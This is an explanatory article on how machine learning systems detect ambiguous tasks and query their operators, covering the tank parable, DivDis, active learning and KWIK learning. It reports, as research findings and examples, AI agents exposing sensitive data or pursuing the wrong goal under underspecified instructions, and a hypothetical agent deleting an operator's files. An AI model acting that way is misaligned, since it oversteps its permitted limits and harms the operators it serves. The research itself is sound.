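# How AI systems detect that a task is ambiguous and ask their operators

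## What an ambiguous task is, and why a system should ask

People tell a machine learning system what they want by giving it examples or instructions, and either can fit more than one task. Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of building a system that detects this and asks which task the person meant instead of guessing. "Inductive" refers to induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular examples. The standard illustration is a story about tanks.

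*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI act as its makers intend. It recounts a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network scored so well after so few photographs that the researchers grew suspicious. They checked the pictures and found that every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

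The tank story's events probably never happened. The essayist Gwern looked for a primary source for years and found only secondary sources citing one another (*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*). The versions differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether what the network had detected was cloud, shadow or badly developed film. Citations usually lead back no further than a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a legend. In their version, the network looks for tanks hidden in a wood, and the pictures with tanks are sunny. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) cites the same article but makes the pictures with tanks cloudy. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the network being shown had only learned to tell bright pictures from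 dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. Gwern also doubts that a modern image network, trained in the usual way on brightened and darkened copies of each picture, would fail in this way.

The tank story still works as a parable whether or not it happened. The Army's photographs covered only two of the four combinations of tank and weather.

| Photograph | In the training set? | Right label if the task is to sort by tank | Right label if the task is to sort by light |
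|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloudy | Yes | American | American |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | No | Soviet | American |
| American tank, sunny | No | American | Soviet |

Every label in the set is correct, and more photographs of the same two kinds would not help. The Army would need to add one labelled picture of a Soviet tank under cloud, or of an American tank in sunshine.

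The *operator* is the person who set the task and could supply that label. An *interpretation* is a candidate account of what the operator wants, such as "sort by tank" or "sort by light". *Task ambiguity* means that the evidence at hand fits several interpretations that call for different actions. If the interpretations give the same label, as both do for a Soviet tank in sunshine, the system has nothing to ask. A *query* is a question, or a request for a label, that the system puts to the operator. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, usually so that the operator can decide.

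Written instructions can have the same problem. Suppose a shop's website has an automated test that checks that an order of exactly £50 ships free, but the program waives the delivery charge only above £50, so the test fails. The operator tells a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs): "The free-delivery test is failing, please fix it." The agent can make the test pass by changing either the program or the test, and the two edits differ only in whether an order of exactly £50 ships free. If no document in the project records the delivery policy, the agent can't work out which edit is right, however well it programs, but the operator could tell it in a sentence.

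An instruction like this is *underspecified*, meaning that it omits information needed to identify the intended result or states it ambiguously. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, compares runs with full instructions to runs in which part of the instructions is ambiguous or missing. Agents more often pursued the wrong goal when the goal was ambiguous, and more often left the task unfinished when it was missing. They made tool calls towards another goal in 4.9 per cent of runs with full instructions, 72.8 per cent with an ambiguous goal and 27.2 per cent with a missing goal. Of the 59 ambiguous-goal runs with such calls, only 17 still completed the task. Agents left out the final action in 26.1 per cent of runs with an ambiguous goal and 71.7 per cent with a missing one. Omitting a restriction did more harm than stating it ambiguously. On 33 tasks where the forbidden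 tools were always available, agents exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs when the restriction was stated in full, in 56 when it was ambiguous and in 98 when it was missing.

### How researchers stated the problem

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) approaches the problem through value learning, in which a system infers from labelled examples which outcomes people want. Suppose the examples label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad. The system might learn the simple rule that human-shaped things which look happy are good, and build mechanical dolls with smiles. The examples include no dolls, so they don't contradict this rule. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a program, given a training set and a model of the world, could find the dimensions that the training set neglects. The program could then generate queries that resemble the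 earlier examples but differ along a neglected dimension. In the tank example, such a query would be a picture of an American tank on a sunny day.

Taylor and colleagues credit the name to that agenda and state the problem for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and for AI systems generally. They want robust techniques for automatically detecting when the training data leave a case undetermined, and for "querying the user only when necessary". The last condition rules out a system that asks about every case, which would never guess wrongly but would save the operator no work. A system can therefore fail by *over-asking*, which is querying when it needs no answer, or by *under-asking*, which is not querying when it needs one. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes, and they regard a method that is right 95 per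 cent of the time as insufficient where a single error could do great damage.

In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a related problem, robustness to distributional change, in which a model trained on one kind of data is then given another. The model should often still perform well on the new data, and when it performs badly it should detect this and, ideally, act conservatively or ask a person. The paper's example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors and then moved to an office, where it uses harsh chemicals on the carpet or tries to wash a pet. Taylor and colleagues hold that this problem poses the same underlying technical challenge as their own.

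The two problems overlap a lot, but each can occur without the other. Amodei and colleagues also mention a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and makes confident errors on noisy ones. Its task is clear, so asking the operator what they intended would not help. It needs to get better at recognising noisy speech. In the delivery example, the agent may have seen thousands of similar programs and tests, so the situation is familiar, but the task is still ambiguous.

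MIRI's interest in clarification came partly from the type of system it hoped people would build. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, describes a *task-directed* system as one that pursues a semi-concrete objective, such as building a million houses or curing cancer. The talk contrasts this with a system told to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of on reflection, which it treats as too abstract to count as a task. A million houses is concrete enough to start on, but somebody still has to say what counts as a house, and as a good one. The design therefore assumes that people will give a moderate amount of help clarifying the goal and judging the plans, while the system does most of the intellectual work. Operators who had to spell out every detail in advance would be doing much of the job themselves, but a system given no details would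 fill the gaps with whatever rule happened to fit.

### Noise, missing facts and ambiguity

A system can be unsure for reasons unrelated to what its operator wants, and in those cases asking the operator is often the wrong response.

Some doubt comes from noise in the labels. If six out of ten people label a blurred photograph "Soviet" and four label it "American", asking the operator just adds an eleventh opinion. Other doubt comes from not knowing a fact that the system could look up. For example, a coding agent that doesn't know which inputs a library function accepts should read the documentation, which lists them. And some doubt is ambiguity about the task, as with the order of exactly £50. Only this last kind always needs the operator to resolve it, because task ambiguity is by definition what remains after the system has used all the evidence at hand.

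Statisticians call noise *aleatoric* uncertainty and missing knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pair is too narrow for programs that hold conversations, and they add *underspecification* uncertainty, which arises when users leave out information or do not fully define the task. More training cannot remove it, they point out. A model that had learned the answer to every possible question would still have to find out which one the user meant. They write the point as an equation, which for a finite list of possible tasks reads

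P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

Here x is the conversation so far, t is a task the user may have in mind, and y is the system's next output. The probability of y is the average of its probabilities under each possible task, weighted by how likely each task is.

For the photograph of an American tank in sunshine, suppose the classifier gives "sort by tank" and "sort by light" even odds. The label is certainly "American" under the first and certainly "Soviet" under the second, so the probability of "American" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A classifier told to sort by tank, but given a photograph too blurred to identify the tank, would also arrive at 0.5. The operator can resolve the first case by clarifying the task, but the second needs a sharper photograph, and the probability alone doesn't show which is needed.

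A single confidence score is therefore a poor trigger for a query even when it is accurate, and with language-model agents it often is not. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded agents built on four models for up to 50 steps and found that their stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews the case for treating underspecification separately from gaps in a model's knowledge, notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

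Sorting uncertainty by remedy does not produce sharp categories. Kirchhof and colleagues show that researchers' definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict one another even in toy examples. A program that can ask follow-up questions blurs the distinction further, because uncertainty that looked irreducible becomes reducible once the program can ask. The operator cannot always answer, however. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country, can usually supply one, but people sometimes lack the missing context themselves. Questions often leave out context in this way. Min and colleagues, whom Kirchhof's group cite, found ambiguity in 56 per cent of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries.

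### The edge of a concept and a rival concept

Machine learning already had methods for asking people to label examples, but Arbital's *inductive ambiguity*, a page from an online reference work that covered AI alignment, explains why they may not solve the problem. Such methods often assume one concept and use queries to find its boundary. To solve the tank problem, a system must instead notice that a second, quite different concept also fits the data.

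In Arbital's version of the story, the sunny pictures contain tanks and the cloudy ones show empty forest. Brightness is the simplest rule that separates them, so the system will probably learn it first. To find exactly how bright a picture must be to count as a tank, the system then shows the operator plain fields of pixels at intermediate brightness levels. The operator doesn't understand what is happening and truthfully answers that these are not tanks.

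Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cloudy pictures have a brightness of 40 or less and the sunny ones 70 or more, so the boundary could lie anywhere in a gap of 30 units. The system queries a picture from the middle of the gap, is told "not a tank", moves the lower end up to that point, and repeats. Each answer halves the gap. After five answers the gap is 30/32, or a little under one unit, and the system has learned to label a picture a tank if its brightness is about 70 or more. The queries were efficient by the usual measure, and the operator made no mistakes, but the system has learned the wrong concept more precisely and may now be more confident in it. One photograph of a tank under cloud would have helped more than the five photographs of grey fields.

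Active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples to have labelled, can in principle find that photograph. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and picks an example to rule some of them out. In their version of the story, it requests a label for an American tank in sunshine, and the label eliminates the brightness rule. But this works only if "sort by tank" is among the learner's hypotheses. If they all concern brightness, its questions to the operator will all be about brightness.

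Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, questioned in a comment on the Arbital page whether this is a learning problem at all. He observed that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown two proposed classifications of a new picture. The difficulty would then lie in the system's motivation rather than its inductive ability. This seems right for the tank story, since a program that knows what armies are for should guess that the Army cared about tanks.

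Two difficulties remain despite this objection. First, a system can represent what its operators intended and still be built to pursue something else. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people who know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Second, a system can't predict the answer in cases like the £50 order, where even a sensible colleague of the operator, shown the program and the test, would have to ask. As systems get better at guessing, such cases should make up a larger share of the questions they still need to ask.

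To ask well, a system needs a set of interpretations consistent with the evidence and a way to detect when they imply different answers in the current case. Under the strictest rule, KWIK learning, the system answers only when every remaining interpretation gives the same answer. Otherwise, it must judge whether the difference justifies interrupting the operator, then choose a question that will settle it, avoiding irrelevant ones that would try the operator's patience. The builder must train the system to do all this, test whether it does, and keep the queries few enough for a person to answer carefully.

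## Building the set of interpretations the evidence still allows

Suppose a program receives eight labelled photographs, four of cows on grass and four of camels on sand. The animal and the background each predict all eight labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a version of this example to introduce a method for training networks that disagree.

If the program describes each photograph by those two features alone, there are four possible kinds of photograph. A rule gives each kind one of two labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The eight photographs determine the label for two of the kinds, so 2² = 4 rules are still consistent with the evidence.

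| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by animal | Cow | Camel |
| Sort by background | Camel | Cow |
| "Cow" only if it is a cow on grass | Camel | Camel |
| "Cow" if it is a cow or stands on grass | Cow | Cow |

These four rules form the *version space*, the set of all hypotheses consistent with the data. If the builder allows only rules that use a single feature, the first two remain, and labelling one photograph of a cow on sand decides between them. If all four are allowed, that label removes two rules, and the program needs a label for a camel on grass to decide between the other two.

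Listing the whole version space is practical here but not in most other tasks. Five yes-or-no features already allow 2³², or about four billion, possible rules. Builders therefore restrict the rules in advance, which may exclude the one the operator meant. This is why guarantees for such learners usually assume realizability, meaning that the true interpretation is among those considered. A single wrong label can also permanently eliminate the right rule.

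A *Bayesian posterior* is more forgiving, because it gives each hypothesis h a probability instead of keeping or deleting it:

P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h) · P(h)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before any data. Suppose the program considers only the two single-feature rules and gives "sort by background" a prior of 0.9 because backgrounds are easier to detect. Both rules predict the eight labels equally well, so the odds stay at nine to one, and the program is 90 per cent sure that a cow on sand is a camel. If it asks only when its confidence is below 80 per cent, it won't ask about that photograph. If it gets a label anyway, and labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time, one "cow" label raises the probability of "sort by animal" from 10 to 68 per cent. A second "cow" label, on another photograph of a cow on sand, raises it to 98 per cent.

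The posterior can only cover interpretations that its variables can express. Taylor and colleagues observe that a Bayesian tank classifier would become uncertain in the right cases if it had a variable for how much the label depends on light levels. They add that in practice it is quite difficult to find the right variables and update the probabilities efficiently.

### Why networks trained alike share a shortcut

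Builders often train several neural networks on the same data, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) notes that using K networks takes at least K times as much computation as using one. The ensemble is only a sample of the interpretations that fit the data, and it may be a poor one.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They studied systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting point. The resulting networks scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data but diverged on *stress tests*,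 which probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. Networks that differed only in their seed could even rely on different shortcuts.

But changing the seed does not change which feature is easiest to learn. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and once the network can predict every label from the background, few errors remain to push it towards using the animal. Researchers call this preference for easily learned features *simplicity bias*, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a similar preference in a toy model.

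Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters with Waterbirds-CC, a set of composite pictures in which every training example shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. They measured each method's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 per cent. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0 per cent, so neither network had learned to sort reliably by bird, and the operator's answers could not select that interpretation.

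Changing the random seed can therefore change a model's behaviour without producing the rival interpretation that matters. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that adapt to new, unlabelled images by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred pictures ended with almost the same average uncertainty, yet their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. However, copies that adapted independently tended to follow similar paths, which limited the benefit of combining them.

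A shared shortcut also makes it less reliable to choose queries by asking about the cases where the model is least sure. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with one feature that determines the label and another that only accompanies it in most of the data. The model learns from the second feature and becomes confident and wrong in regions with few examples. It should ask about those cases, but selecting queries by uncertainty misses them.

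Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that the right features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the misleading feature does not vary in distinguishable ways across the training environments. It also predicts that a few diverse environments can help more than many similar ones.

### Training networks to disagree

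DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, forces the rival interpretations into the open. It needs the labelled photographs and a pool of unlabelled ones from the setting where the program will work. A single network turns each picture into features, and several small output layers, called *heads*, each turn those features into a label. Training minimises the sum

Σᵢ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(fᵢ)

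The first term is each head's error on the labelled photographs, so every head must fit the evidence. The second is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled pool, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third compares the share of each label in a head's answers with an expected share, which stops a head from labelling every photograph in the pool "cow". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

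Suppose the pool holds 25 photographs of each combination of animal and background, 100 in all. Two heads that both sort by background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equally common labels. If one head switches to sorting by animal, the two agree on 50 photographs and neither head's answer helps predict the other's, so their mutual information falls to zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because a head could disagree on every photograph by sorting by background and reversing its answers on the pool. DivDis penalises this because the mutual information would still be one bit.

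The program then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks for labels on the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A cow on sand would rank near the top. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In one test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and a single well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head. Labelling 32 pictures at random also worked. The operator could also choose without labelling anything new, by looking at heat maps that showed one head relying on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

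Lee and colleagues also derive how many random labels suffice to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, if its error rate is lower than the next best head's by Δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

With a gap of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives 36 labels for two heads and 63 labels for 64 heads. A longer list therefore adds fairly little work for the operator, provided that the gap stays wide and the right interpretation is on the list.

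On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst combination, against 34.8 for the ordinary ensemble. That dataset was built so that the shortcut perfectly predicted the label in training, and the gain was much smaller with a naturally occurring shortcut. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.717 to 0.737. DivDis also missed an interpretation when there were more to find. In collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label, a version with four heads reached only 53.4 per cent accuracy on the hardest image, where guessing would give 50 and the estimated upper limit was 68.7.

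*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general case against relying on such methods. It compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains each new network to contradict the earlier ones on the unlabelled pool. DivDis worked best when the shortcut gave the right label for half the pool, and D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was wrong for all of it. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the shortcut is right throughout the pool, neither method can use the pool to distinguish it from the intended rule. A builder who doesn't know what the shortcut is will have trouble checking which condition holds.

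Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best also lowered scores by up to 20 points, and adding heads did not recover the loss. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with its second-best network scored 49.4 per cent with two heads and 48.4 per cent with five. Benoit and colleagues had an oracle pick the best head each time, so these failures came from the set of interpretations, not from the choice among them.

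They also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still label 20 new pictures in any of 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. One can choose 39 of those labellings so that every pair disagrees on at least half the pictures and none does better than guessing. A diverse set is useful because of the network's bias toward some features over others, which also produces shortcuts. This seems to undercut the strongest hope for DivDis. It can expose a rival interpretation that the network learns fairly readily, but it cannot guarantee that no other rival exists.

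Later methods mostly change what happens to the heads after training. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and weight each by e to the power of minus its number of errors on a few labelled examples. A head with no errors counts about 20 times as much as a head with three. They applied this to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Adding 100 heads to a model with two billion parameters increased its size by only 0.03 per cent. The model scored 88.4 on a standard test without the heads. With them, it scored 86.5 after one example from each part of the test, 88.5 after five and 89.7 after ten. Weights chosen using the test answers reached 93.1, so there were better combinations of the heads than the method found with ten examples from each part. On four other datasets, where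 the data themselves had changed, reweighting brought no improvement, perhaps because no mixture of the heads matched the new task.

Shamsi and colleagues push their copies apart during adaptation and then average the predictions. This made accuracy steadier, but averaging would be a mistake in a system that is supposed to ask, because the average hides whether the copies conflict or the photograph is just blurred. *Diversify and Conquer* keeps the disagreement but uses it to flag pictures that belong to none of the known categories. Disagreement can therefore mean that the object is new, even when the operator's task is clear.

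All these methods compare answers for a fixed set of pictures. For written instructions, a program can instead sample possible clarifications and compare the resulting answers, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does.

### Querying where the interpretations disagree

Once a learner has several interpretations, it can use them to choose its queries. In *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied in 1992, several hypotheses that fit the data vote on each new case, and the learner requests a label where the votes split. An algorithm that Cohn and colleagues published in 1994 requests a label whenever any two remaining hypotheses disagree. If the labels are correct, each one rules out at least one of those hypotheses.

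How many labels this takes depends on how widely the good hypotheses disagree. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the *disagreement coefficient*, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) writes as

θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

Here h\* is the true rule, and B(h\*, r) is the set of hypotheses that differ from h\* on at most a fraction r of cases. DIS is the set of cases on which at least two of those hypotheses disagree, and P is the probability that a case is in that set. The supremum (sup) is in effect the largest value of the ratio for any r above the target error ε.

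A rule might call a picture a tank if its brightness exceeds some cut-off. If pictures are spread evenly over the brightness scale, the cut-offs that err on at most 1 per cent of pictures lie within 1 per cent of the scale on either side of the true one. Together they disagree on 2 per cent of pictures, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger if there are 1,000 equally common kinds of picture and each rival rule differs from the true one on a different kind. Each rival errs on only 0.1 per cent of pictures, but together they disagree on all of them, so the coefficient is 1,000. A task with many independent exceptions resembles this second case, and the operator may have to rule on each exception.

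The coefficient never exceeds 1/ε and is often far smaller. In an example from *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023), with flat boundaries in d dimensions and cases spread evenly over a sphere, it grows only as √d. When the coefficient stays bounded and the true rule is in the set, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, according to *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015). Without assumptions about the distribution, the number of labels can grow in proportion to the number of cases, according to *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017), because confusing cases may keep arriving.

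In these results, error and disagreement are both frequencies over a single distribution of cases. If that distribution contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, "sort by animal" and "sort by background" never disagree. The learner then has no reason to ask which rule is meant, and its guarantee of low error holds for either rule but doesn't cover a cow on sand. Taylor and colleagues object that active learning usually assumes either a very simple set of hypotheses or test cases drawn independently from a distribution available during training. They consider both assumptions far too strong for general use. Deployment can itself change the distribution. In their example, the Soviets learn of the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones.

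A learner that composes its own examples can test cases outside the distribution, but it may produce what jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, calls "weird" questions, like the grey fields in Arbital's tank story. One remedy is to draw the questions from a realistic model of the cases a person might meet. For causal models, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) replaces frequency with a search for the smallest change to an observed situation that would make two candidates disagree. By that standard, moving one cow from grass to sand is enough to reveal the ambiguity, even if cows rarely stand on sand.

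## KWIK learning, which answers only when every interpretation agrees

A learner with a low error rate on one distribution of cases can still get every case outside it wrong. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a stricter standard, KWIK learning, which assumes no distribution. The learner may decline to answer only a limited number of times, and every answer it gives must be accurate.

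The idea came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Some of its algorithms estimate the results of each action separately and track which estimates rest on enough experience to be reliable. Li and colleagues defined this tracking as a learning problem in its own right.

### The rules of a KWIK run

Before a run begins, the learner knows the set H of possible hypotheses, a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The environment then picks the true rule h\* from H. It picks adversarially, meaning that the learner's guarantee has to hold for the least convenient choice. Each round then has these steps:

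1. The environment picks an input x, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the true output y = h\*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees an observation of the true output. This may be y itself or a noisy version of it, such as y plus a random error that averages zero.

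A run may fail with probability at most δ, and the learner may output ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times. Ideally, B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of features.

For a system with an operator, H is the set of interpretations, x is a case the system encounters, and the observation is the operator's reply. The learner gets no feedback after a prediction, which fits an operator who answers questions but doesn't check the rest of the work.

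The adversary need not represent anyone hostile, because a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of inputs also holds when deploying the system changes which inputs it receives.

Li and colleagues compare their framework with two older ones. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of labelled examples and must then do well on new cases of the same sort. In mistake-bound learning, it answers every case and learns from its errors.

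| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | A fixed distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When the learner sees labels | At the start | After each mistake | After each ⊥ |
| What the guarantee limits | The error on later inputs | The number of mistakes | The number of ⊥ outputs, with no mistakes |

Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have output ⊥. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the limit exponentially larger.

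### A bar with four patrons

The simplest KWIK learner memorises. It outputs ⊥ the first time it receives an input, stores the reply it gets, and repeats that reply whenever the same input appears again. If the replies contain no noise, it abstains at most once for each possible input. It never generalises, so it is practical only when there are few possible inputs.

The *enumeration algorithm* does generalise. It maintains the version space and computes what each hypothesis in it predicts for the current input. If they all agree, it outputs the shared prediction. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ and deletes the hypotheses that the reply contradicts. Since the hypotheses disagreed, each abstention deletes at least one of them, and the true one always survives. The algorithm therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

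Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights from who is present, but doesn't know who plays which part. With four patrons, Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee, there are four possible instigators and three possible peacemakers for each, which makes 12 hypotheses. Suppose that Bob is the instigator and Cy is the peacemaker.

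| Group present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Hypotheses predicting no fight | Output | Reply | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Cy, Dee | 0 | 12 | No fight | None | 12 |
| Ann | 3 | 9 | ⊥ | No fight | 9 |
| Ann, Bob | 2 | 7 | ⊥ | Fight | 2 |
| Bob, Cy, Dee | 0 | 2 | No fight | None | 2 |
| Ann, Bob, Cy | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | No fight | 1 |

The algorithm gets the first group right before it has learned anything, because the peacemaker must be one of the four. By the fourth group, it has determined that Bob is the instigator but not whether Cy or Dee is the peacemaker. Both are present, so the prediction is the same either way and the algorithm doesn't need to ask.

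This run needs three abstentions. The enumeration bound allows up to 11, and memorising could take 16, one for each possible group. (Li and colleagues give a slightly looser bound of n(n − 1) for n patrons, which is 12.) The learner can't actually abstain 11 times in this bar, because the first abstention always removes at least three hypotheses.

### Rules with infinitely many versions

A learner can handle some infinite sets of hypotheses with very few abstentions. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly travels through a network and tries to find the lowest-cost of three paths. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights (1, 2, 0). The agent starts with the middle path, which has four edges with features (1, 1, 1), at a cost of 3 each, and one with features (1, 0, 0), at a cost of 1. The path's total cost is 13.

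Weights of (1, 1, 1) also fit these five observations perfectly. An agent that adopts them will estimate that each of the other paths costs 14, although the top path actually costs 12, and it will take the middle path forever.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. The bottom path has an edge with features (0, 1, 1), which equal (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so this edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the whole path must cost 14. The top path has edges with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the earlier observations produces. The learner outputs ⊥, the agent tries the path, and the observed cost of zero determines all three weights. Each abstention adds a feature vector that is not a combination of the earlier ones, so with d features and no noise the learner abstains at most d times.

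The same algebra applies to language. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) treats training examples as linear equations whose unknowns are what each part of the input contributes to the output. Suppose a program has seen correct translations of "New York weather", "Boston weather" and "Boston hotels" into a formal search language. It can't tell whether "New" or "York" maps to the city, because the two words always appear together. It can still translate "New York hotels", since both mappings give the same result. It has to decline "York hotels", because "York" refers to New York under one mapping and to no city under the other.

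If the true mapping is in the set of mappings, every translation such a program gives is correct. No program with the same guarantee could answer more inputs, because on any other input at least two consistent mappings conflict and either could be true. However, the program works from a fixed set of examples, and nothing limits how often it declines.

KWIK learning can also handle the difficulty in the tank story, where two different concepts fit the data. Li and colleagues' *union algorithm* runs a separate learner for each kind of rule and outputs ⊥ if any learner does or if their predictions differ. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from x to some unknown point, and the other assumes that it is a straight-line function of x. After abstaining twice, the union algorithm has been told that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4. The only distance function that fits both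 answers is the distance from 4, and the only straight-line function is x/3 + 4/3. When x is 1, the learners predict 3 and 5/3, so the union algorithm abstains again, receives the answer 3 and drops the line learner.

With k learners, the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of their separate limits plus k − 1. Adding a learner for another kind of concept therefore raises that maximum by only the new learner's own limit plus one question to the operator, though someone has to think of including that kind of concept.

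Noise makes all this much more expensive. Suppose the learner has to estimate the probability that people will apply a certain label to one type of picture, and each reply is a single person's yes or no. Li and colleagues give the bound

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

To be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence, the learner needs about 185 replies. It would need only one if it could observe the probability directly. For linear rules with noisy replies, the bound rises from d, the number of features, to roughly d³/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is ten million, before constants and logarithmic factors.

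In 2016, Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features. They suggested extending the framework to neural networks and thought this would very likely require different statistical assumptions.

### What it costs never to be wrong

With a million hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm may abstain up to 999,999 times. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, or fewer than 20 for a million hypotheses.

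An unhelpful sequence of cases can make the enumeration algorithm ask as many questions as its limit allows. Suppose a rule labels a picture "tank" if its brightness reaches a cut-off, and there are a million possible cut-offs. If the pictures arrive in order from brightest to dimmest, each reply rules out only one cut-off. A learner that could choose its pictures would find the cut-off in about 20 questions by halving the remaining possibilities each time, but a KWIK learner has to take them in the order they arrive.

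*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an even starker example, in which the correct answer is "yes" for exactly one input and "no" for all the others. An operator might, for example, want an agent to delete all but one of 1,048,576 files. An agent that may not make mistakes has to ask about each file until it finds the one to keep, which could take 1,048,575 questions. An agent that may make mistakes can delete files until someone objects. It will make only one mistake, but counting mistakes doesn't measure how bad they are, and this one deletes the only file the operator wanted.

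Between these extremes, Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing a few mistakes removes most of the abstentions. For each input, their algorithm counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the minority is small, it gives the majority's answer, because a mistake would eliminate nearly all the hypotheses. If the minority is large, it abstains, because learning the correct answer will eliminate many hypotheses either way.

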